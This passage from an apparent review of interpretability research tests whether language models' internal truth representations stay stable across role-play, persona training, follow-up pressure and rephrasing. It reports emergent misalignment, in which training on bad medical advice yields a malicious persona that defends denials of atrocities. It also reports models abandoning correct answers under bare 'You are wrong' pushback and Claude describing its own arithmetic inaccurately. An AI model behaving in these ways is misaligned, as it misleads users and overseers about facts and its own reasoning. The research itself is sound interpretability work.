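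Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, which helps to separate two things that a truth probe might detect. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may believe it too, or may know better and want the character to be wrong. A model could likewise represent both what is true and what its current character believes. A probe's output should change with the role if it detects the character's beliefs, but not if it detects the author's knowledge. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to track the Assistant's beliefs to imitate it, but they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

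### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" already written in the model's turn and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. This let them score both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. They trained a logistic regression on the activations from general questions, mostly basic science, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

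To summarise the results they used a margin score. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before its conversion to a probability, and let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the correct and incorrect answers to question $q_i$. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −5. A conversation that lowers every score equally leaves the margin unchanged. This is useful because the conversation about consciousness pushed the scores of both correct and incorrect answers towards "not factual". The margin is a total, so a negative value doesn't mean that every question reversed.

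Their simplest test was a short scripted exchange. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, and two examples follow, including one in which the model affirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the instruction alone, a probe trained without a preceding prompt separated correct from incorrect answers much less well. After the examples, it gave the incorrect answers higher factuality scores. The model's accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and the researchers also saw both reversals in Qwen 3 14B.

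The probe may have learned which answer the prompt called for, which would be another case of aliasing. So the researchers trained a new probe on general questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers applied the retrained probe after the scripted conversations about consciousness and chakras. Gemma had not produced either conversation, and the one about consciousness was a published exchange with another model. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers, not the probe's.

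| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's margins followed the same pattern. For general facts, they stayed positive and roughly level in both conversations. For questions about the conversation's topic, they became negative, meaning the probe now gave higher factuality scores to the answers that the researchers counted as wrong.

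Some of the steadiness on general facts was built in, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on held-out general questions in these same conversations. They did not use the topic questions for this choice, and the contrast between the two kinds of question appeared at every later layer where the probe worked at all, from about layer 24 onwards. A label-free probe of the kind Burns and colleagues proposed did worse, often scoring below chance after the conversations even on general facts.

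A negative margin, like a below-chance AUROC, doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. For the consciousness questions, "correct" also only means matching the researchers' answer key, which counts denial as right. The chakra questions have less disputable answers, and the reversal was just as clear there.

Several further tests support the idea that the reversal depends on the role the model is playing. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margins changed in much the same way, so who wrote the model's lines made little difference. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. It would be odd for a model to change its beliefs with every message,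 so Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is the better explanation.

They also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its own replies. This moved the readings on chakras much of the way back, though the margin stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a falling margin is not enough to predict worse answers.

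Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after the model had apparently written a tale, on request, about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test. The researchers take this as a sign that playing a part matters more than reading about the topic. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the role, because the stories make claims about an imaginary world and the conversations make claims about the real one, and a model could respond less to a story for that reason alone.

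The readings also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, though a little less strongly, but they hardly moved in the 4-billion-parameter version. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context. A tester who uses a small model to save money could therefore miss the effect.

In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model at the token just before its answer, along a direction that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation, steering made "Yes" more likely on the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. On the questions about consciousness, its effect was similar in both settings. A steering direction that works as expected in one long conversation may therefore behave differently in another. The experiment provides little evidence about the reversed probe readings, because those came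 from a different direction at a later token.

### Fifteen figures from history

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 personas whose beliefs are on record. Ten were historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted (*era-believed*) and 120 false claims on matching topics that the person would have rejected (*era-false*). "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is an era-believed claim for Darwin.

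Both kinds of claim are false, so a probe that tracks only truth should score them about equally, whatever role the model plays. If it tracks what the character believes, only the scores of claims believed in the character's era should rise towards those of true statements.

The researchers trained probes on plain true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark had published. They then put each claim in the user's turn, recorded the activation at its last token, and rescaled the probe's score $s$ as

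$$z = \frac{s - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}$$

where $m_{\text{false}}$ and $m_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of false and true statements. False statements then average 0 and true ones average 1, and a shift of 0.05 covers a twentieth of the distance between them.

The lightest way of creating a persona was a system prompt describing the character. Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, so it had clearly adopted the role. The probe's scores fell for every category of statement, but least for era-believed claims. At layer 56, scores for these claims fell by 0.86 less than scores for era-false claims, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. That figure appears to be on the probe's original scale. In Qwen 3 8B, the gap was only 0.033 on the rescaled version of the scores, and it was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

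The role therefore changed the activations, but far too little for the model to represent the aether as it represents established facts. Modern truths that the character would have rejected showed no significant drop of their own. This suggests that the model retains the author's knowledge while writing the character's lines.

### Training a persona into the weights

Training can make a role more than an instruction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds:

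- *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- *Character training* began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer replies that fit the description, then trained on descriptions of itself in character.
- *Emergent misalignment* is the name for what happens when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Here the training data was bad medical advice.

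Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. Someone who gives harmful medical advice is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such advice pushes the Assistant towards a malicious character.

The researchers also adapted two behavioural tests from earlier work on how deeply models believe facts that training has implanted. In the challenge test, they put a false claim in the model's turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. Another model judged whether the reply defended the claim or reasoned from it. These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

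| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Answers that reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts in Qwen 3 8B came in the same order, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15. After persona fine-tuning, outdated claims that people of the era believed scored 0.43 on Llama's rescaled probe, while true statements they also accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the score for the outdated claims by only 0.05, so most of the 0.43 must have been present before training, presumably because outdated science sounds plausible.

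The 14.2% defence rate should also be compared with a baseline. The same fine-tuned models defended true claims from the period only 64.9% of the time when told that experts disagreed, so they gave way fairly easily in general. They defended era-false claims 0.5% of the time, so the persona did make them somewhat more likely to defend beliefs that fitted it. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character. For example, a model could give up the aether and still answer as Darwin.

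### How large the difference is

The +0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from the two categories of statement, out of 13 tested, with the largest shifts: denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Averaged over all 13, the shift was about 0.11 in Llama, close to the figure for character training, and about 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B, the same as for persona fine-tuning. These averages make the change look less broad than Sturgeon and colleagues suggest, though it is reasonable to look where an effect is strongest.

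The 56% defence rate, by contrast, covers all 13 categories. These models often defended false claims even about ordinary facts, where the probe had moved by only about 0.01. The challenge test therefore partly measured a general tendency to defend any claim. But the misaligned Llama defended its false claims more often than true ones (56% against 35%), which that tendency alone doesn't explain.

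A better-controlled comparison used 7,049 training examples each for the medical advice and for answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The probe shift in Llama was +0.44 for the medical advice and +0.17 for Lovelace. The misaligned model defended 45.8% of its claims and reasoned from 90.8% of them, compared with 3.3% and 25.8% for the Lovelace model. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, although the two models were tested on different claims.

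Whether the probe is frozen or refitted matters most for character training. At layer 56 in Llama, the gap between era-believed and era-false claims was +0.201 with probes refitted to the trained models and +0.04 with the original, frozen probe. When the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the averages that define 0 and 1, the gap was +0.39. All three gaps are positive, but they differ too much for any of them to be a good estimate of how far the model's beliefs moved. For emergent misalignment, the frozen probe gave a larger shift than the refitted one, +0.48 against +0.29 on denials of atrocities.

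The +0.124 in the table is less reliable than it looks. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it in one place as a shift and in another as a gap between era-believed and era-false claims at layer 30. They also report that Llama's original probe did no better than chance around that layer once the statements were in chat format. Its AUROC at layer 56 was 0.92, so the figures from that layer deserve more weight. Llama's behaviour is also evidence of a real change, since it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training than before.

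Character training and emergent misalignment produced models that maintained their claims, while prompting and persona fine-tuning mostly produced fluent role-play. A tester who saw only each model's first answer could not have told the two groups apart.

### Why both results can hold

Lampinen and colleagues found reversals after a few messages, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on a persona moved the probe only slightly. At least four differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

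| Difference | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Last token of a claim in the user's turn | Partly |
| Content of the context | A conversation asserting claims on the topic | A description of the character | Partly |
| Kind of question | The model's consciousness; chakras | Outdated science and history | No |
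| Probe training | Answered questions, including opposite-day ones | Plain statements without chat formatting | Partly |

The position of the token could matter because a "Yes" in the model's own turn is an assertion by its character, whereas the model can assess a claim in the user's turn without speaking for the character. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the claims in the model's turn and report no significant change. This is evidence against the turn being the whole explanation, but they still used complete statements rather than a bare "Yes" or "No" after a question.

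The contexts also differed in content. By the end of the consciousness conversation, the model appeared to have spent several turns discussing the topic of the questions, whereas a system prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether. The steadiness of general facts within each conversation fits this explanation, and so does the swing between the two sides of the argument. Stories had only a weak effect, so mentioning a topic isn't enough. The most informative next experiment would be to have a model argue for the aether as Darwin for ten turns and then apply both probes, which nobody has done yet.

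A model may hold its view of chakras or its own consciousness less firmly than its view of the aether. Even with no context, Gemma was less accurate on the first two topics than on general facts. To test whether the topic affects how firmly a model holds its view, a researcher would need questions about the model and about physics that it answers equally well at the start, each paired with a conversation that pushes it toward the wrong answer.

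The probes may also have measured different things. Adding opposite-day examples made little difference to the reversals in the two long conversations, so those examples aren't responsible. But they can't separate truth from what the speaker sincerely believes. A person playing opposite day knows the real answers and gives the opposite ones, so truth and belief have the same labels. The two differ when a character sincerely claims to be conscious or to channel energy through chakras. The probe could then have tracked the character's beliefs while another part of the activations still represented the facts. Claims believed in Darwin's era would be good training data for separating the two, since he sincerely held some of them.

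The two sets of experiments also had no models in common, so differences in training could explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama was so steady. Size alone seems unlikely to explain it, because Gemma's larger versions changed more than its smallest one.

The most likely of these explanations seem to be the content of the context and what each probe measures, and both could be true. Either would be compatible with stable structure for the question about sound, because a conversation on another topic leaves the readings on general facts roughly unchanged. For the question about qualia, a reversed reading could mean that the model changed its assessment, or that the probe was measuring the character's view from the start.

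### Follow-ups that add no information

A conversation can change a model's answer without assigning the model a new role. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated one of three follow-ups for nine turns: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". None of these gives a reason for a different answer, though "You are wrong" is presented as a correction.

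On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% when it was told "Think again". Repeating the question without a follow-up changed accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points in a smaller sample, so the wording of the follow-up caused most of the fall. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 80.4% to 50.0% when each "You are wrong" came with a rewording of the question. Under the same treatment, GPT-4o fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on a test of general knowledge. These models are all old now, so the figures are a reason to run the test on a current model, but they don't estimate how it would do.

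He and colleagues describe the changes with a simple probability model. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy at turn $i$, $p_{TF}$ the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and $p_{FT}$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

$$a_{i+1} = (1 - p_{TF})\,a_i + p_{FT}\,(1 - a_i)$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{i+1} = a_i$, which gives

$$a_{\infty} = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

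Suppose a model abandons 10% of its right answers each turn and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy will settle at $0.05/0.15$, or 33%, whatever its starting accuracy. About 6.7% of its answers will still switch between right and wrong each turn, half in each direction. Accuracy can therefore stay constant while individual answers keep changing, just as it can across paraphrases.

The long-run figure is a projection and can fall well outside the observed range. With the follow-up "Are you sure?", Gemini's projected accuracy on the mathematics problems was 25.8%, but its measured accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the ten turns the researchers ran. The formula also assumes that the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right, but a model that has already changed its answer twice may well be more likely to change it again.

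The researchers then tested whether activations could help predict a changed answer before it happened. They saved the last-token activation from each layer of Gemma 3 4B at each turn, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would change its answer at the next turn. They used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Under "Think again", the reported score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and then stayed level. Under "You are wrong", it never exceeded 0.58. "Are you sure?" produced too few changed answers to train a probe.

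It isn't clear what the 0.89 measures. He and colleagues say they evaluate the probe by its accuracy, but they label the plotted values as predicted probabilities, and an average probability wouldn't show how often the probe was right. They give no error bars. If the values are accuracies, the result under "Think again" is strong. But layer 3 is early enough that the probe may be detecting something simple, such as how many turns have passed or whether the model has already changed its answer. A tester could check this by training a classifier on those two facts alone, then measuring how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

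Such a probe would still help flag answers that are about to change. But it predicts whether an answer will change, not what the answer is about, so it could work equally well for sums and for sound. The probe barely worked when the model was told "You are wrong", which suggests that a flat contradiction can overturn answers that showed no sign of being unsettled, at least none that a linear probe could detect in one small model.

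## Intervening on the computation and tracing it

A probe reads activations without changing them, so even a perfect score leaves open whether the answer depends on what the probe reads. Suppose the later layers work out the answer from a weighted sum $u \cdot h$, and the probe reads truth along a direction $w$ at right angles to $u$. Moving the activation any distance $c$ along $w$ then gives

$$u \cdot (h + c\,w) = u \cdot h + c\,(u \cdot w) = u \cdot h$$

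If no later layer uses the information a probe detects, changing that information can't change the answer, however accurate the probe is. In a real model, later layers use many directions in the residual stream, but the stream has thousands of numbers per token, which leaves plenty of room for information they don't use. This is one possible reason why Jayabahu's steering along the direction of a perfect probe made almost none of the model's false answers truthful.

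### Making the same exchange under every framing

A tester can narrow patching down to a single variable and exchange it between two matched items, such as the questions about sound in water and in a vacuum. Let $h_T$ and $h_F$ be their activations at the same layer and token, and let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The tester runs the vacuum question and replaces only the part of its activation that lies along $w$:

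$$h_F' = h_F + (w \cdot h_T - w \cdot h_F)\,w$$

The model finishes its calculation from $h_F'$. If the answer depends on this variable, "No" should become "Yes", and the reverse exchange should turn the "Yes" about water into "No". When the question is "Is it impossible for sound to travel through a vacuum?", the exchange should turn "Yes" into "No". A direction for the word "Yes" wouldn't cause that change.

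The tester then makes the same swap in French, with the options reordered, and after ten turns about cooking. The direction and the layer stay fixed, as with a frozen probe. Success on an isolated question isn't enough, because the steering direction that Lampinen and colleagues used had the opposite effect on chakra questions after the scripted conversation.

As with rewordings, looking only at whether the answer flips can mislead. If an exchange adds 3 to the log-odds, $\log[P(\text{Yes})/P(\text{No})]$, in every framing, its effect is consistent. But the answer changes from No to Yes when the log-odds start at −2 and stays No when they start at −5.

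The tester also needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same size would do, which means moving the activation as far along a random direction as the real exchange moved it along $w$. Simply doing the exchange along a random direction would hardly move the activation, because a random direction in so large a space is almost at right angles to the difference between $h_T$ and $h_F$. Directions that carry other information, such as whether a question is about liquids or metals, make a stricter comparison, because later layers are more likely to respond to them.

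There is no matched pair with known labels for qualia, but a tester could take the component from settled questions about the model, such as "Are you a language model?" and "Are you a human?", and insert it while the model answers "Do you experience qualia?" If this changed the answer in the same way under every framing, it would be good evidence of stable structure, because the answer would depend on a variable that also matters for settled questions.

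### Exchanging one step of an algorithm

Researchers call an exchange like this an *interchange intervention*. It is most informative when they have a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, because they can then predict which exchanges should change the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested such hypotheses in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) on Alpaca, an early chat model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount fell within the range.

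One hypothesis was that Alpaca first computes whether the amount is above the lower bound, then combines the result with the upper bound. For example, the answer is "Yes" for a prompt with a range of $1.30 to $8.55 and an amount of $3.50. The table gives the hypothesis's predictions for this prompt when the lower-bound result is replaced with the result from each of three other prompts.

| Prompt that supplies the variable | Its own answer | Above its lower bound? | Predicted answer after the exchange |
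|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00, range $4.00 to $9.00 | No | No | No |
| $9.50, range $4.00 to $9.00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $6.00, range $4.00 to $9.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two prompts have the same answer, but only the first should change the result. If the exchanged component encoded only the next word, both prompts would change the result.

Wu and colleagues used training to find which part of the activation held the variable. They learned a rotation of the 4,096-number activation and how many of the rotated coordinates belong to the variable, choosing both so that exchanging those coordinates gave the predicted answers as often as possible. They measured *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of exchanges after which the model's answer matches the prediction.

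This accuracy was at least 0.85, Alpaca's accuracy on the task itself, for the lower-bound hypothesis and for a version with a variable for each bound. It peaked at about 0.72 for two other hypotheses, one in which the model compares the amount with the midpoint of the range and one in which it stores the range as a single variable. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two hypotheses and 0.60 for the other two, so the gap in favour of the first two is larger when measured against these baselines.

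The researchers also report that the learned alignment still held when they changed the inputs and instructions. This early version of the test across framings covers one simple task in a model that is now very old, so it is useful today mostly as a method.

### When the wrong direction changes the answer

The learned rotation has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, a search can find a part of the activation that changes the answer when exchanged, even though the model doesn't use that part in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this illusion arises. The illusion requires one direction that correlates with the property but has no effect on the output, and a second, dormant direction that hardly varies in ordinary runs but would affect the output if it were changed.

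A small example shows how the two combine. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, and a positive value would make the model answer "Yes". True statements therefore lie at $(1, 0)$ and false ones at $(-1, 0)$. Now exchange the component along the diagonal $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_F' = (-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

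The second coordinate is now 1, so the model answers "Yes". The diagonal also works perfectly as a probe, giving true statements a positive score and false ones a negative score. But exchanging either coordinate alone doesn't change the answer, because no later layer uses the first and the second is 0 in both runs.

A tester can check for this problem by exchanging the whole activation. In the example this gives $(1, 0)$ and the answer stays the same. A tester should be suspicious when exchanging part of an activation has a larger effect than exchanging all of it. The tester can also check whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces by itself. Here no ordinary run has a second coordinate of 1. A comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal the problem, because most of them would have much less effect than the diagonal. Repeating the exchange under other framings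 wouldn't reveal it either if both coordinates behave the same way there.

The paper argues that if the illusion exists in one dimension, it will also exist in larger subspaces, since one can add directions that hardly vary with the property.

### Asking for the correct option or the wrong ones

A multiple-choice question has the same answer key whether a prompt asks which option is correct or which options are incorrect. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test what happens when a model's internal states are swapped between the two framings. The prompts asked the model to reason step by step and then pick either the "Correct" or the "Wrong" options. The paper tested Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B on 4,607 questions from 17 subjects of the MMLU exam (MMLU-17) and on 1,015 Chinese medical questions (MedQA-CH).

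The researchers added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of every prompt. They padded the instructions to equal length so that this token had the same position in both framings. Then they ran one prompt, saved the token's whole activation at layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM, and put it in the same place while the model processed the other prompt. The model then wrote its reasoning and answer as usual. They did this in both directions.

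The table shows accuracy before and after the exchange. The overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both framings, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

| Model and test | Accuracy, "Correct" prompt | Accuracy, "Wrong" prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-17 | 65.52% → 66.53% | 65.38% → 66.31% | 75.46% → 76.63% |
| GLM, MMLU-17 | 66.47% → 69.21% | 68.74% → 72.36% | 72.96% → 78.21% |
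| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.12% → 80.26% | 74.36% → 77.45% | 78.10% → 81.58% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.91% → 76.82% | 73.54% → 77.92% | 78.67% → 82.48% |

The overlap tends to rise whenever accuracy does, and it takes no account of questions where both framings led to the same wrong option. A more direct measure of inconsistency is the share of questions answered correctly under exactly one framing. If the two accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the overlap is $J$, the share answered correctly under both is

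$$b = \frac{J\,(a_1 + a_2)}{1 + J}$$

and the share answered correctly under exactly one is $a_1 + a_2 - 2b$. On MMLU-17 this fell from 21.1% to 17.3% for GLM, but only from 18.3% to 17.6% for Qwen, a difference of about 34 questions out of 4,607.

Another measure in the study suggests that much of the change in Qwen had no particular direction. After the exchange, the model ruled out more of the incorrect options on 7.25% of MMLU-17 questions and fewer on 7.17%. Because the model always chose its most likely token, random sampling can't explain these changes. But a small edit can alter one word early in a long chain of reasoning, which may change everything after it.

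The two framings unsurprisingly had separable activations, since the prompts differ in the word that specifies what to list, and a model has to register that word to follow the instruction. The separation mostly disappeared when Gao and colleagues shuffled the framing labels, so it wasn't due to chance. But this control can't show whether the activations contained a different decision about the question or just a record of which instruction the model had read. The researchers also chose the layers by how clearly the framings separated, which favours layers where that record is strong.

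The rise in accuracy in both directions is harder to explain. Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions with the "Correct" prompt rose from 77.12% to 80.26%. If the exchanged activation carried a complete decision, each prompt would produce the other's answers, so the two accuracies would swap and the overlap would stay the same. Qwen's accuracy would then have fallen to 74.36%.

The model may have combined two attempts at the question, since it still had its own prompt as well as the activation from the other one. A plain vote across both framings, with no exchange, reached 80.20% on the same questions, almost the same as the 80.26%. Gao and colleagues argue that the exchange adds more than voting does, because a vote over the exchanged runs reached 81.56%. That lead is about 14 questions, and the corresponding lead for GLM was about 6.

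The scoring could also account for some of the gain. The researchers used two wordings of each instruction and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with both. This score can rise because the model gives the same answer under both wordings more often, even if it is no more accurate with either one.

When the researchers inserted a random activation from the same layer, the replies changed more than after the matched exchange, with a median similarity to the original reply of 0.62 instead of 0.88. They don't report accuracy or overlap for this condition, so we can't tell whether the improvement needed an activation from the other framing. It would also help to exchange activations between the two wordings of the *same* instruction as a control. If accuracy rose just as much, the contrast between "correct" and "wrong" would not be the cause.

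The study therefore shows that the activation at this added token can affect the answer, but it gives much weaker evidence of a shared variable for the answer. The result may also not carry over to ordinary prompts, which lack this token, because the same swap at the last ordinary token changed the replies much less.

In a separate experiment without the added token, the researchers steered the models along the average difference between the two framings. Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions was 84.83% when steered by 2 units at layer 25, but 22.76% when steered by the same amount at layer 15, about what guessing among four options would give. A tester needs to check the strength and layer before drawing conclusions from a steered answer, because steering too strongly can stop the model from doing the task.

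### Steering a behaviour that varies with framing

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) combined framing tests, probes and steering in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They wrote 653 descriptions of mild emotional difficulty, put each into six framings, and recorded replies from seven open models. They labelled each reply as restrained and supportive or as more interpretive, meaning it inferred psychological problems the user hadn't described.

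A framing that resembled clinical notes had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of an interpretive reply by about 6 ($e^{1.809}$) compared with the plain version. Mentioning a mental health support setting made almost no difference. The size of the effect for individual models is less certain. The main text gives Gemma 9B's rate of interpretive replies under the clinical framing as 63%, but the appendix gives 96%.

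Some of these changes may be appropriate. In the researchers' example, the plain version comes from someone who has been feeling unsettled, while the clinical version begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". A reader could reasonably take the clinical version as a request for a professional interpretation. Another version adds new information, a worry about relationships and daily functioning. If a judge had been asked whether each rewrite kept the meaning, it might have rejected both.

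The probes predicted the type of reply from the model's activations. Bedoui and colleagues trained them on five framings and tested them on the sixth, where the probes' balanced accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.89 to 0.94. Bedoui and colleagues argue that the probes still detected something beyond vocabulary, because the probes worked on a new framing. This argument would be more convincing if the word-only classifier had done worse on the same framing, but they don't report that comparison.

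A bigger problem is that the researchers took each activation from the last token of the finished reply. By then the model had processed the whole reply, so a probe could detect an interpretive reply from its text. To look for a cause of the reply, they would need activations from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

The researchers also steered the models, using the average difference in activations between the two types of reply. Moderate strengths made interpretive replies less common in several models, particularly Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5B, without making disengaged replies much more common. At higher strengths, the effect partly reversed in several models. Each model was tested on 50 prompts. The researchers report no comparison with random directions, so some of the reduction might come from disturbing the model in any direction.

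Even with that control, the result would show only that the intervention can change the behaviour, not that the framings change it through the same mechanism. To test this, a researcher could compute the average difference between activations under the clinical framing and the plain one, subtract it from the model's activations as it reads a new clinical prompt, and see whether the replies become as restrained as they are under the plain framing.

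### The same count with different answers

Counting gives a more exact test because the tester sets the correct number. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, but it answered 10 when commas separated the words, so its answer depended on the list's formatting.

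Probes nevertheless recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly from the activation at the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, which answered 8 for the ten apples, they explained over 99% of the variance in the count at every layer after the input. In the 3B model, they still explained about 95% at layer 26, where the wrong answer becomes fixed. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count correctly and that a late feed-forward network overwrites it.

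Venkatesh used the *logit lens* to follow the answer through the layers. This method applies the model's final conversion from vector to token scores at an earlier layer to show which number scores highest there. The table shows the results at layer 26 of the 3B model for five phrasings of the ten-apple question.

| Phrasing | Top number entering layer 26 | Top number leaving it | Model's answer |
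|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the top number before layer 26 is the same, but the model gives different answers. In the "tally" row, it answers correctly although the top number is 8 both before and after that layer. So the number the logit lens shows at layer 26 doesn't determine the answer.

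The shared top number is weaker evidence than it seems that the same internal state led to different outputs, because many different activations can have the same top number, and 10 can lead 14 by a wide or narrow margin. The feed-forward network at layer 26 raised the score of 14 relative to 10 by 1.75 points under the original phrasing and by 1.06 under "how many". If 10 had entered the layer with a hypothetical lead of 1.5 points in both cases, the network would have put 14 ahead under the original phrasing but not under "how many". Two similar states could therefore produce different answers without any special mechanism for one phrasing.

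The probe may not have read the count either. In its training prompts, every extra apple also made the list one token longer, so the probe could have predicted the count from anything in the activation that tracks position. This matters because Qwen 2.5 3B, which counted ten apples correctly, still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them. The list still had ten items, but only nine were apples. A better probe would be trained on lists of equal length that contain different numbers of apples.

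Interventions partly support the claim that the late network causes the error. Venkatesh replaced its output at layer 26 of the 3B model with an average taken from lists of unrelated words. The answer for ten apples changed from 14 to 11, and the answer for eleven became the correct 11. In the 1B model, removing the output of the corresponding network at layer 14 never corrected a wrong answer, and with 12 or 15 apples it changed the answer from 8 to 16. The late networks affect the error, but if one of them were simply overwriting a correct count, removing its output should usually restore that count.

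Swapping activations between phrasings would be more informative. A researcher could take the final token's whole activation entering layer 26 in the "how many" run and insert it into the run with the original phrasing. If the answer changed from 14 to 10, that activation would already contain the relevant difference. If the answer stayed at 14, the later layers would be getting the difference from earlier tokens through attention. The researcher should repeat this with many lists, because the experiments used only one prompt per condition. Running each experiment with ten random seeds added no information, since the model always chose its most likely token.

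The trigger seems fairly specific. In the 3B model, commas, line breaks and vertical bars between the words all restored the correct answer, and with each separator the network at layer 26 favoured 10 over 14. The 1B model answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat" or "the", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. A probe score pooled over all these lists could be high without predicting which lists the model would count correctly.

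### Tracing the path to an answer

Interventions test a variable that the researcher already has in mind. An *attribution graph* can suggest variables to test by mapping routes from a prompt to the model's answer. To build one, researchers train *transcoders*, which approximate the model's feed-forward networks using a larger set of *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or topic. The researchers then estimate how much each feature active on the prompt contributes to later features and to the scores of possible answers.

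In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route computed the approximate total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Claude described its method as the textbook one of adding the units and carrying the one. That method would have given the same total, but it matched neither route.

The same line of work found features that were active for the same concept in several languages. For the question about sound, a tester would hope to find the features for the physics in both the English and the French graphs, with other features handling the language of the reply. Shared features are still only candidates, since a feature can appear in both graphs and matter much more for one answer than for the other.

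Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, used attribution graphs to study changes in tone. They ended each question with one added word, which was polite, unrelated (such as "banana"), or an insult at one of three levels of severity. Across seven models, unrelated words often lowered accuracy as much as insults did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 45.9% with an unrelated word and to 46.9% with the worst insults, while polite words made no significant difference. The models had to answer in a single token. When they could write freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

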